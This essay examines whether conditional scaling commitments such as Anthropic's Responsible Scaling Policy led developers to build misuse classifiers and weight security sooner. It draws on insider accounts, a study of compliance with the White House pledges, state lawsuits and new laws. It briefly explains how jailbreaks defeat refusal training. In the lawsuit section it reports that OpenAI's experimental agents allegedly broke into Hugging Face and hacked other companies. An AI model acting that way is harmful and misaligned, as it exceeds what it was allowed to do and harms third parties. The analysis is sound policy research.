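# Did conditional scaling commitments make AI developers build safeguards earlier?

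## What the commitments promise and what would count as an effect

An if-then commitment, also called a conditional scaling commitment, is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) developer about its future models. If a model reaches a stated level of dangerous capability, the company will not train it further or release it until stated protections are in place. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first set of such promises in September 2023, and its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Supporters argue that the promises make companies build protections sooner than they otherwise would. Sceptics argue either that companies would have built the protections anyway or that companies weaken or abandon the promises when the protections are late.

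Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gave the standard example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, consumers must have no easy way to get that help from it. Karnofsky defined the novice as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The condition is met when the model's advice would give such a person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. The developer may then offer the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should neither release the model nor keep it. Karnofsky added that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs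 appear.

People who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect it soon also expect real protections soon, while those who expect it late or never are agreeing to little more than a programme of tests.

### Thresholds, required safeguards and delay

Developers publish their if-then commitments in policies known as safety frameworks. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) is a good example because it separates capability thresholds from required safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing protections no longer suffice. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, Anthropic set the threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to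 make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Each threshold has required safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms.

When that version took effect, Anthropic was holding all its models to ASL-2. At this level the company trains a model to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy, runs automated detection of misuse, and keeps its systems secure enough to stop most opportunistic thieves. A model that crosses the CBRN threshold must meet the stricter ASL-3 standard. Anthropic must then show, by having testers attack the system, that people with realistic resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help from the model consistently, and that the company can find and close any breach quickly. It must also protect the model against theft by criminal gangs, terrorist organisations,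 corporate spies and most insiders. The standard does not cover state programmes that single out Anthropic, or roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected the security requirements alone to occupy 5 to 10 percent of its employees. It reserved ASL-4 for still more dangerous models and had not yet defined most of that level's requirements.

Anthropic has to make the case that a model is well short of the threshold. If it cannot, it treats the model as having crossed it.

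What happens when ASL-3 is due and not ready is less drastic than the word "pause" suggests. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking answers in the dangerous field, switching to a weaker model there, or moving the model to an isolated network. Only if these failed would the company withdraw the model from use or, where the gap lay in security, delete it. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. A missing protection against misuse would not by itself have stopped training, since Anthropic considered the security standard sufficient for that purpose. (Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.)

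### Which developers have made such promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve developers had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six other signatories, including Mistral AI in France and Zhipu AI in China, that had not yet published a framework.

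A developer can have a framework without having made an if-then commitment. All twelve developers describe protections for released models, and eleven cover theft. But only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. By METR's tally, only six have all five elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Even among these six, thresholds may not be tied to specific protections. Karnofsky pointed out that in 2024 Google DeepMind listed its thresholds and possible protections without specifying which protection went with which threshold.

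The promises are also no longer purely voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework. Each company chooses the standards in its framework but, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains, must then follow what it has written. This makes the effect of a promise harder to measure, because the law may explain the timing of any safeguard that appears after it.

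### Misuse classifiers and weight security

Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of safeguard. One is the misuse classifier, a separate AI model that monitors users' messages and the main model's answers and blocks a defined class of dangerous content. Developers want classifiers because training a model to refuse has proved unreliable. Users find jailbreaks, which are patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. The most worrying is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that defeats the protections on most questions in a dangerous field. When Karnofsky wrote in 2024, reliable refusal was an open problem with no guarantee of a solution by any particular date, so a company that promised ASL-3 was promising something it did not yet know how to deliver.

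Weight security means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers and can undo its refusal training with a little more training. A classifier therefore gives little protection if the weights are easy to steal, and weight security doesn't stop a customer from asking the model for a recipe and getting it. Karnofsky's example and the CBRN threshold in Anthropic's policy each require both kinds of safeguard.

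### Three questions hidden in one

The claim that commitments "made developers build safeguards earlier" combines three questions. Did the company build the safeguard to keep its commitment? Did the safeguard arrive earlier than it would have without the commitment? Was it ready before the dangerous capability was? The second question depends on what the developer would have built, and when, if it had made no if-then commitment.

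A hypothetical developer promises in January 2024 to have a misuse classifier running before it has any model that can help a novice build a weapon. The classifier goes live in June 2025. The developer finishes its first such model in August 2025, unless the table gives another date.

| What went on inside the company | Launch without the promise | Did the promise cause it? | Was it earlier? | Was it ready in time? |
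|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers paid for the classifier to keep the promise, and nobody else wanted it yet | December 2025 | Yes | Yes, by six months | Yes |
| Managers paid for it to keep the promise, but a large customer would soon have insisted on the same thing | June 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineers had started on it in 2023 for reasons of their own | June 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Managers paid for it to keep the promise, but the dangerous model came sooner than planned, in April 2025 | December 2025 | Yes | Yes, by six months | No, two months late |

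An outsider would see the same public dates in the first three cases, with a promise followed by a classifier and then a dangerous model, but the promise brought the classifier forward in only one of them. The promise also brought the classifier forward by six months in the last case, which looks like a failure from outside.

A commitment could in principle delay a safeguard, if a company with a working classifier held it back until the threshold required it, to avoid slowing answers and wrongly blocking some customers. A company could also comply without the intended safeguard, by using the interim measures that Anthropic's policy allowed, so compliance does not establish that the safeguard was ready.

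### Kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence of motive comes from the people who worked on the safeguards. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Anthropic stated that its security, red-teaming (attack-testing) and other safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of reaching ASL-3 in time. More recently, Anthropic has described its public safety goals as a "forcing function", something that compels an organisation to finish work it might otherwise postpone. But these are a company's statements about its own policy, and the company has an interest in the policy looking effective. Karnofsky is not a neutral source either, since he went on to lead the 2026 rewrite of the RSP. Even a candid employee can only guess what the company would have done without the commitments.

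The order of events is easier to check. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an October 2024 outline of the ASL-3 safeguards the company was then building. These included classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, and a rule that no one may access the model weights without another person's authorisation. The dated outline makes it hard to argue that Anthropic finished the safeguards first and labelled them ASL-3 afterwards. However, it does not help distinguish between the first three rows of the table, and Anthropic noted there that many of the security measures were already in place.

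Dates are also weak evidence of readiness because nobody observes the day a model becomes dangerous. Developers infer it from tests, which can underestimate a model's abilities. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Caution can instead make the inferred date too early. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several developers applied stronger safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. Those safeguards may have come well before the real danger. The date also depends heavily on judgement. In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026)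 compares that declaration with a company document dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. Both can be true, since the declaration rested on what Anthropic expected of future models.

Anthropic also had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because under the old RSP doing so set off expensive work or even a pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic gave this as one reason for the 2026 rewrite.

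A close match between a company's promise and the safeguard it builds is another clue to whether the promise had an effect. If a company promises protection against CBRN weapons and then builds a classifier that blocks that subject and little else, the promise appears to have shaped the classifier. But worry about biological weapons might have led the company both to write the promise and to build the classifier, with neither causing the other. A match is also weaker evidence when the promise is loosely worded. Anthropic deliberately left open how many hours of attack-testing ASL-3 required and what result would count as a pass, so quite different classifiers could have satisfied it. The commitments also change over time. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Outside checks are scarce, and Bengio and colleagues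 found no standardised audits of whether developers comply with their frameworks.

Comparing developers comes closer to testing the counterfactual. If companies with a threshold for some danger built the safeguard early, and companies without one built it late or never, that would be evidence that the promises had an effect. But companies choose whether to promise, and the ones that do may be those that already cared most about safety or had the most money for safety staff, in which case they would have been early anyway. The cases are also not independent. Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, as Williams and Freund note, and a developer with no promise of its own may copy a safeguard that a rival built because of one. Such copying would shrink the visible gap between them even if the promise was the only reason the rival built the safeguard.

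A final test is whether work on safeguards slows after a developer relaxes a promise. If it does, the promise was probably sustaining the work. If it doesn't, that is some evidence that other motives were enough. This test at least compares a company with itself. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the obvious case, but it is hard to interpret. The company kept its commitment to ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, and it replaced the stricter future requirements with public goals that have target dates. One goal was to develop an in-house method of finding jailbreaks in its classifiers that was at least as good as the combined efforts of its outside bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the completion date as October 6, 2026, almost three months ahead of the target. A sceptic can read this as proof that the work needed no threat of a pause.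 A supporter can reply that a published deadline is itself a kind of promise, and that Anthropic was by then also working under California's law.

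## The view that the commitments produced the safeguards

Supporters of if-then commitments believe that a company works harder on a protection after announcing that it will need one. METR set out the reasoning in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after Anthropic published the first such policy. According to METR, such a policy commits a developer to succeed in improving its security and its defences against misuse if it wants to keep building more capable models, and does not replace that work. To write one, a company has to decide which model abilities its present protections could not handle, and therefore what it must improve first.

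Karnofsky, whom METR credits with help on the framing, has since listed three aims he had in 2023: getting developers to work urgently on protections, trying out practices that regulators might later require, and building more agreement about the risks. He says the first aim never depended on unbreakable promises, because a company that has publicly called a protection necessary will be embarrassed to go without it and will work to avoid that.

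METR's original text supports this recollection. It allowed a developer to continue without adequate protections if competitors were creating unacceptable risks and every other remedy had failed. But the developer would have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. METR expected companies would still put protections first to avoid making such an admission.

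By 2024 Karnofsky also stressed the value of a schedule. In his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he imagined a company that expects its models to reach a threshold in a certain number of years. The company could then work out when it would need jailbreak-resistant restrictions and secure storage, and staff its teams to match. He also hoped for a "race to the top", in which developers compete on protections because they cannot release powerful models without them.

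Chris Painter, METR's policy director, advises companies on their frameworks. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter argued that without a framework, executives see the teams that improve the models as the source of new products, and regard security and safety as worthwhile but separate. With a commitment, they see that a missing protection could hold up the next model. Painter reported having seen companies hire and spend on protections in ways they probably would not have otherwise.

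Anthropic reached a similar verdict on itself in February 2026, when it replaced its policy. It had hoped the RSP would act as an "internal forcing function", with staff treating safeguards as requirements for training and launching models and so developing them faster. It concluded that the RSP "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave its misuse classifiers as the example. It also credited the RSP with encouraging other developers to adopt similar policies and helping to inform early AI policy. But it acknowledged that the thresholds had produced little agreement about risk, because tests could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous, and that governments had moved slowly. These admissions make the review somewhat more credible, but Anthropic credited its own policy with the successes and attributed the disappointments largely to immature testing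 and the political climate.

### How a published goal changes work inside a company

The process begins with leaders who declare a goal and show that they mean it. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) describe how Anthropic did this. Amodei, the company's chief executive, spent 10 to 20 percent of his time on the RSP for three months and wrote several drafts from scratch. Another cofounder spent half their time on it over the same period. Amodei thought this sent employees a meaningful signal, and the board made the policy a formal directive.

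Employees then have to know the goal and know that their colleagues know it too. That lets an engineer who needs another team's help point to the goal without first persuading that team that AI-assisted weapons are a serious danger. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic described sending all employees its evaluation reports and quarterly updates on progress towards future protections. It also found that the policy gave people a shared basis for arguing about timelines, headcount and trade-offs.

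Somebody must also notice when an ordinary business decision puts the goal at risk, and at Anthropic this is the job of the Responsible Scaling Officer. Karnofsky, who advised the officer, recalls that the officer regularly met people from many departments and heard about decisions across the company that might weaken its resistance to jailbreaks. Anthropic also let employees report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously. So a team whose plans threatened the goal would meet objections, and the dispute could go up to the company's leaders. If the company missed the goal anyway, it would be publicly embarrassed, its leaders would be annoyed, and the people responsible could expect worse performance reviews.

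Some of this pressure continues after a safeguard is in place. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky has since watched colleagues debate whether to exempt a customer from the classifiers or change how the classifiers work. Often someone points out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. Anthropic can still weaken a safeguard, but this makes it harder to do so quietly.

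### Why classifiers needed coordination

Karnofsky's strongest claim is about jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved its level of resistance to them, in the narrow fields its classifiers cover, without something very much like the RSP. He says researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy, but he recalls that the research was relatively quick and that much of the difficulty lay in getting the rest of the company to use the result.

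His list of the tasks involved shows why. Engineers have to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems fast and cheap to run, and rework them whenever the classifiers change. Other staff have to deal with customers whose harmless requests are blocked and decide which customers to exempt. Some businesses get Claude through other companies' platforms, so Anthropic must also ensure that those companies run the same classifiers under the same rules.

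The people responsible for these tasks have different managers, priorities and opinions about what is dangerous. A failure in one place can undo good work elsewhere. For example, a classifier on Anthropic's own site hardly helps if an attacker can reach the same model through a partner's platform that lacks it. Karnofsky thinks that without a company-wide goal, only some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and the overall protection would have been weak.

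Karnofsky has a strong impression that jailbreak resistance received the priority it did because of the RSP. He accepts that companies coordinate many departments whenever they launch a product, but considers jailbreak resistance an odd goal for a business. It takes computing power and staff time, and irritates some paying customers, to prevent a rare disaster.

Anthropic made part of this argument well before the classifiers went into service, so it is not just hindsight. In May 2024, the company wrote that the work involved so many teams that it needed a high level of central coordination, and that strong executive support had been essential. It added that carrying out the policy had drawn attention to questions, projects and dependencies that "might otherwise have taken longer to identify". Anthropic was therefore claiming an effect on timing as well as motive, although it did not estimate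 how much time it had saved.

### The declared goal or the threat of delay

The insiders agree that the policy had an effect but disagree about why. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to the declared goal and little to the threat of a pause. As he remembers it, the old RSP never made staff sacrifice everything else to meet the safety targets. People acted because they knew the company had announced a goal and its leaders supported it. He concedes that the embarrassment of missing a public goal is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models. But he expects more specific and realistic goals to make up some of the difference, much as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

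Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training, put more weight on the penalty. In May 2024 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that the RSP had put safety teams "under the same pressure as our product teams". If a model reached the ASL-3 threshold before the protections were ready, Anthropic could not release it or earn money from it. About once a week, someone from a safety team asked Joseph when such a model would arrive. The team's deadline depended on when a model reached the threshold, which Joseph, as head of training, was well placed to estimate. Amodei had likewise advised other companies in 2023 to make staff expect that missed safety deadlines would delay training and product launches.

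The two accounts are closer than they first appear, because Karnofsky is mainly arguing against a pause, meaning an open-ended halt to development that competitors might not join, while Joseph's example is a late product. Under the 2025 rules, a missing misuse protection could delay a release but would not by itself have stopped training, so the people working on classifiers mainly faced the smaller penalty of a delay. That penalty was probably also more believable, since employees can easily imagine their company holding back a model for a few weeks but may doubt that it would stop development for years.

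Karnofsky says the urgency disappeared when Anthropic turned from ASL-3 to planning for ASL-4, although the policy still threatened a pause. This could help separate the two explanations, since the threat was evidently not enough to produce urgency on its own. But staff may have stopped believing the threat. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change since February 2025, so at least some colleagues knew that the threat might be dropped.

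Each witness also had a reason to favour his own account. Karnofsky led the effort to remove the implied promise to pause, which is easier to justify if the promise had little effect. Amodei and Joseph spoke while Anthropic was encouraging other developers and governments to adopt such commitments, and a policy with a serious penalty is easier to recommend.

Joseph's interview also complicates the claim that commitments lead developers to build protections earlier. One thing he liked about the RSP was that it postponed burdensome measures until they were needed. If he expected dangerous models in two years and they took ten, Anthropic would not put the most burdensome protections in place in the meantime. Such a schedule speeds up a company that would otherwise have neglected the work, but not one that would have built the protections as soon as it could, and it might even give that company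 a reason to wait.

### Ambitious, achievable and clearly beneficial

Karnofsky argued from this experience that forcing functions work best when the commitments are tough but doable (80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, interview recorded in July 2025). He later added that the goal should be clearly beneficial in a wide range of circumstances.

A target that is too easy changes nothing. A target that is out of reach leaves staff to choose between projects that will probably fail and small improvements that will never add up to the requirement. It also gives the company a reason to argue that its models have not crossed the threshold. The target must be beneficial, because a forcing function will drive people towards a bad goal as effectively as a good one. Karnofsky worries that commitments can take up the time of the employees who care most about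 safety. People who find a requirement unreasonable may also satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

He judges Anthropic's own targets by this rule. The target for jailbreak resistance was ambitious but proved achievable. The ASL-3 security standard had a more mixed effect because employees understood it in two ways. On one reading, the company could meet it without much extra effort. On the other, it had to stop even sophisticated insiders with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. He judges the ASL-4 goals to have been nowhere near achievable.

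But a company often learns what is achievable only by trying. In 2023 Amodei said that a released ASL-3 model must never produce dangerous weapons information, even when world experts attacked it, and that this would take research breakthroughs. A manager applying Karnofsky's rule strictly at that point might have rejected the target. By May 2025 the policy required only that people with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get such help consistently. Research made the target achievable, but so did Anthropic's decision to restate it. If the 2023 version helped start that research, it was still useful even though it looked unachievable.

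Whether a developer can meet a commitment also depends on its size. A large developer can respond by expanding its security department, but a small one could have to stop all its other work. Painter reported a conversation with someone whose whole team was 30 people. To implement the strong security these frameworks call for, that person might have had to move everyone onto it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the forcing function as a past success. It says that the public goals the company now sets itself should be "ambitious, yet achievable", and Anthropic promises to grade its progress towards them openly.

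### How reliable the insiders are

80,000 Hours notes that Karnofsky's wife is a cofounder and president of Anthropic, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

Even so, he has doubts about the results. He is unsure whether resistance to jailbreaks in a few fields was worth the effort Anthropic put into it, or whether moderate resistance across many fields would have been better. He also suspects that the emphasis on protecting model weights drew attention away from duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack, and he accepts some of the blame for that emphasis.

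These doubts are about the value of the work, and if anything they strengthen the claim that the RSP caused it. Karnofsky would have little reason to complain that the RSP had pushed people towards weight security if they would have done the same work anyway. But he was arguing for rewriting the policy, and that argument is stronger if the old policy had a large effect but directed work badly than if it made no difference.

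Some of the testimony is also less independent than it looks. In the July 2025 interview, Karnofsky cited a security team that said it could not meet the RSP without more people, and then got them. He was recalling a public statement by Anthropic, probably Amodei's remark in a 2023 speech about having to hire more staff, so the two accounts may well be one piece of evidence. Joseph's interview and Anthropic's review, both from May 2024, likewise give the same figure of about 8 percent of employees working on security. Anthropic credited the RSP with helping the security team set priorities and motivate changes. But it expected the share of staff working on security to grow because more valuable models would attract more thieves, which is a reason to hire security staff with or without an RSP.

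Painter's testimony is valuable because Painter is the only one of these witnesses to report an effect at companies other than Anthropic. But Painter did not name a company that had hired more people or a safeguard that had arrived sooner. METR also lists Painter and Karnofsky among those who helped to frame the original idea. None of the four disputes that commitments lead companies to do more, and all four helped to design, adopt or carry out such policies.

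Karnofsky and Joseph offer their strongest evidence on motive. They could see what colleagues worried about and which projects got staff, and they describe the same pressure even though they explain it differently. They offer much less evidence on timing. Karnofsky says that Anthropic would not have reached its present resistance to jailbreaks without a policy like the RSP, but he does not say when it would have reached a weaker level of resistance without one.

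Karnofsky also does not expect the mechanism to work everywhere, because it relies on people inside the company taking the policy seriously. If a developer adopted a framework mainly to look responsible, he expects it to have little or no effect and to be dropped once it becomes burdensome.

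## The view that the safeguards would have been built anyway

A company might protect its models for reasons other than a promise. Customers may insist on it, lawyers may fear a lawsuit, officials may apply pressure, and employees may believe the danger is real. If these reasons were enough, a safety framework mostly recorded what the company was going to do anyway.

Nobody has argued this case at length, but parts of it appear in studies of corporate pledges, in critics' remarks about the RSP and in Anthropic's own statements. In an online debate, one critic guessed that the RSP's priorities accounted for 15 to 20 percent of Anthropic's safety-related work, and attributed most of the rest to other ideas about the risks and to what helps the company sell its products. But the critic also thought the RSP had caused a lot of the security effort and determined which protections got priority.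 The guess is therefore weaker evidence that classifiers and weight security would have been built anyway than the low percentage suggests.

### Commercial reasons

A rival that stole a model's weights could offer the same service without paying to train it, so a developer has reason to guard the weights even if the model couldn't help anyone build a weapon. This risk is also why Anthropic expected in 2024 that its security staff would grow. The company had announced some security measures before it had a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), so the policy cannot explain those measures.

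Business customers also push AI developers to improve security. *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on these customers. Companies that hand their documents and code to a supplier usually want proof that it is secure, such as a SOC 2 audit report or an ISO 27001 certificate. To get either, the supplier has to control access to its systems and plan for break-ins, which also makes model weights harder to steal. Anthropic takes its customers' bargaining power seriously. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors about its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. The dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

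But customers mostly care about their own data, and neither standard specifies how hard a model's weights must be to steal. This fits Karnofsky's complaint that the RSP drew effort towards weights and away from duller security work. Customers would have pushed for that duller work. So commercial pressure probably explains much of Anthropic's ordinary security, and less of what it did specifically to protect the weights.

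### Fear of lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks. Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they mainly accuse OpenAI of hurting children and misleading adults, but they also object to AI agents that hacked other companies.

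California followed with a lawsuit on November 16 over an attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California wants court orders against the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

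All these suits came too late to cause the safeguards that developers introduced in 2025, though companies could have feared lawsuits earlier. But the states are mostly suing over harm that has already happened to identifiable people, and legal pressure seems to work best in such cases. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, two months after Florida sued. The same month, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. A weapons classifier is meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet, so there is no victim to sue.

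The size of a possible catastrophe also weakens the legal motive. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful.

Legal exposure also depends partly on the promises. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it had appropriate safeguards while breaking its own internal policies. If a company breaks a published promise, a plaintiff can quote it in court. Fear of a lawsuit may therefore make a company keep a promise it would otherwise have neglected, or make its lawyers insist on vaguer wording next time.

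Plaintiffs can similarly use a developer's frank statements about risk against it in court. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), quotes executives' warnings about catastrophe as evidence against their companies.

Some of the eight states have asked for something close to a court-ordered if-then commitment. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports demands to restrict work on self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models are aligned with human values.

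### Government pressure and the White House pledges

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published its first RSP, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary pledges to the White House. They agreed to test their models for risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to protect unreleased weights from outsiders and insiders. Officials had therefore raised both of ASL-3's main concerns before ASL-3 existed. Eight more companies joined the pledges that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

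Anthropic's transparency pages list international commitments, including those from Seoul and a G7 code of conduct, as related to its RSP. A single safeguard can therefore help the company keep several commitments. By June 2026 the US government was also willing to use export controls to make Anthropic withdraw models.

The White House pledges are a rare case where we can see what companies did after making promises without an if-then structure. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined all 16 companies that made them. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own wording. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs.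 They agreed on about 76 percent, and the full team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, then Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73, while Apple came last with 13. Weight security was the weakest of the eight areas, averaging 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero on it. Its three indicators were security practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees could access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each satisfied two of the three, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme.

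A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have a good reason to keep security arrangements secret, and they had not promised to publish them. Some of the 16 companies also develop few models of their own. But for each indicator, at least one company disclosed enough to satisfy it, so Wang and colleagues argue that the others could have revealed more.

The results count against the view that commercial and government pressure would have been enough. By 2024 a leading model was expensive to train and worth stealing, and the White House had obtained an explicit pledge to protect it, yet most companies showed no evidence of doing so. All 16 companies did report their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Reporting capabilities also advertises the model, which gives companies a commercial reason to do it that they mostly lack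 for a programme to catch disloyal employees.

Supporters of if-then commitments might conclude that the pledges failed on weight security because they had no capability threshold. The pledges covered models more powerful than those already available, but they did not require a company to withhold a model if tests found it dangerous. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) identified this gap three months after the first pledges and recommended pre-release reviews that depended on the results of risk assessments.

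The scores do not really support that conclusion, though. Microsoft tied for first place on weight security before it had published a safety framework. Google DeepMind had published one in May 2024, but Google satisfied only one of the three indicators. Because the study covers so few companies and secrecy affects the scores, it cannot show whether a threshold would have helped. It does show that a company can make a public promise and still have no visible evidence of the protection a year or more later. Wang and colleagues make the related point that outsiders cannot tell whether companies changed their behaviour because of the pledges, and they want companies to publish a report on what they did about each pledge.

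### Employees' convictions and the selection problem

The convictions of the people who work at these companies are the hardest of the four causes to dismiss. Nolan reports that Anthropic told prospective investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that this concern exists within the company. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence of what people there believe. But Amodei has also put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. A chief executive who believes that could order a weapons classifier without a policy requiring it, and employees who shared the belief would press for one.

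Karnofsky's account is compatible with this view, since he thinks such policies depend on people who take them seriously. He once expected developers to compete over the wording of their policies, and thought the wording would improve what they did. He now puts more weight on employees than on wording, and expects companies with committed employees to do good work in the spirit of a policy and other companies to copy the parts they can see.

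This sharpens the selection problem in any comparison of developers, because committed employees may explain both a strict commitment and good safeguards.

The White House study contains a hint of this. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, while those that signed in September 2023 scored 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring, so extra time is unlikely to explain the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the pledges better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, also scored higher, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the rest. These leading companies also have more money and attract more scrutiny, so belief in the dangers may not fully explain their higher scores.

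A clean test of this view would need a developer with many worried employees and no commitment, but such companies are hard to find because worried employees tend to ask for a policy. OpenAI offers a different kind of evidence. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and alleges that the company kept running dangerous tests despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If that is true, employees' concerns were not enough to secure adequate safeguards, even at a company with a safety framework.

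Researchers' convictions and a company's commitments may also depend on each other. A few dozen convinced researchers could have built a classifier without the RSP, but they would still have had to persuade the teams that ran the servers and dealt with customers.

The sceptic's best answer is that Anthropic's leaders were also convinced and could have given those teams orders. I think this makes it likely that Anthropic would have built some kind of classifier even without the RSP.

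 It does not settle when the classifier would have been ready, or how strong it would have been.

### The laws that followed

From 2025, binding rules became another possible reason to build safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all apply to developers of the most capable models, though with different requirements. In July 2025 the EU also published a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

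| Rule | Applies from | Documents and reports | Protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | August 2025 | Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and report serious incidents | The Act requires developers to reduce serious risks and secure their models. Signatories also agree to make protections robust to jailbreaks, to plan for insiders and non-state thieves, and to proceed only if the remaining risk is acceptable under criteria they set themselves |
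| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Large developers publish a framework covering thresholds, protections and security for unreleased weights. They also publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large developers publish a similar framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |

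A developer could obey the California law with a modest framework and no weapons classifier. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omits the ban. The European rules require the most, since they call for actual protections, although signatories of the Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

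None of these rules applied when Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. But the EU had adopted the AI Act in 2024, so Anthropic could anticipate the European rules, and they may have had some influence.

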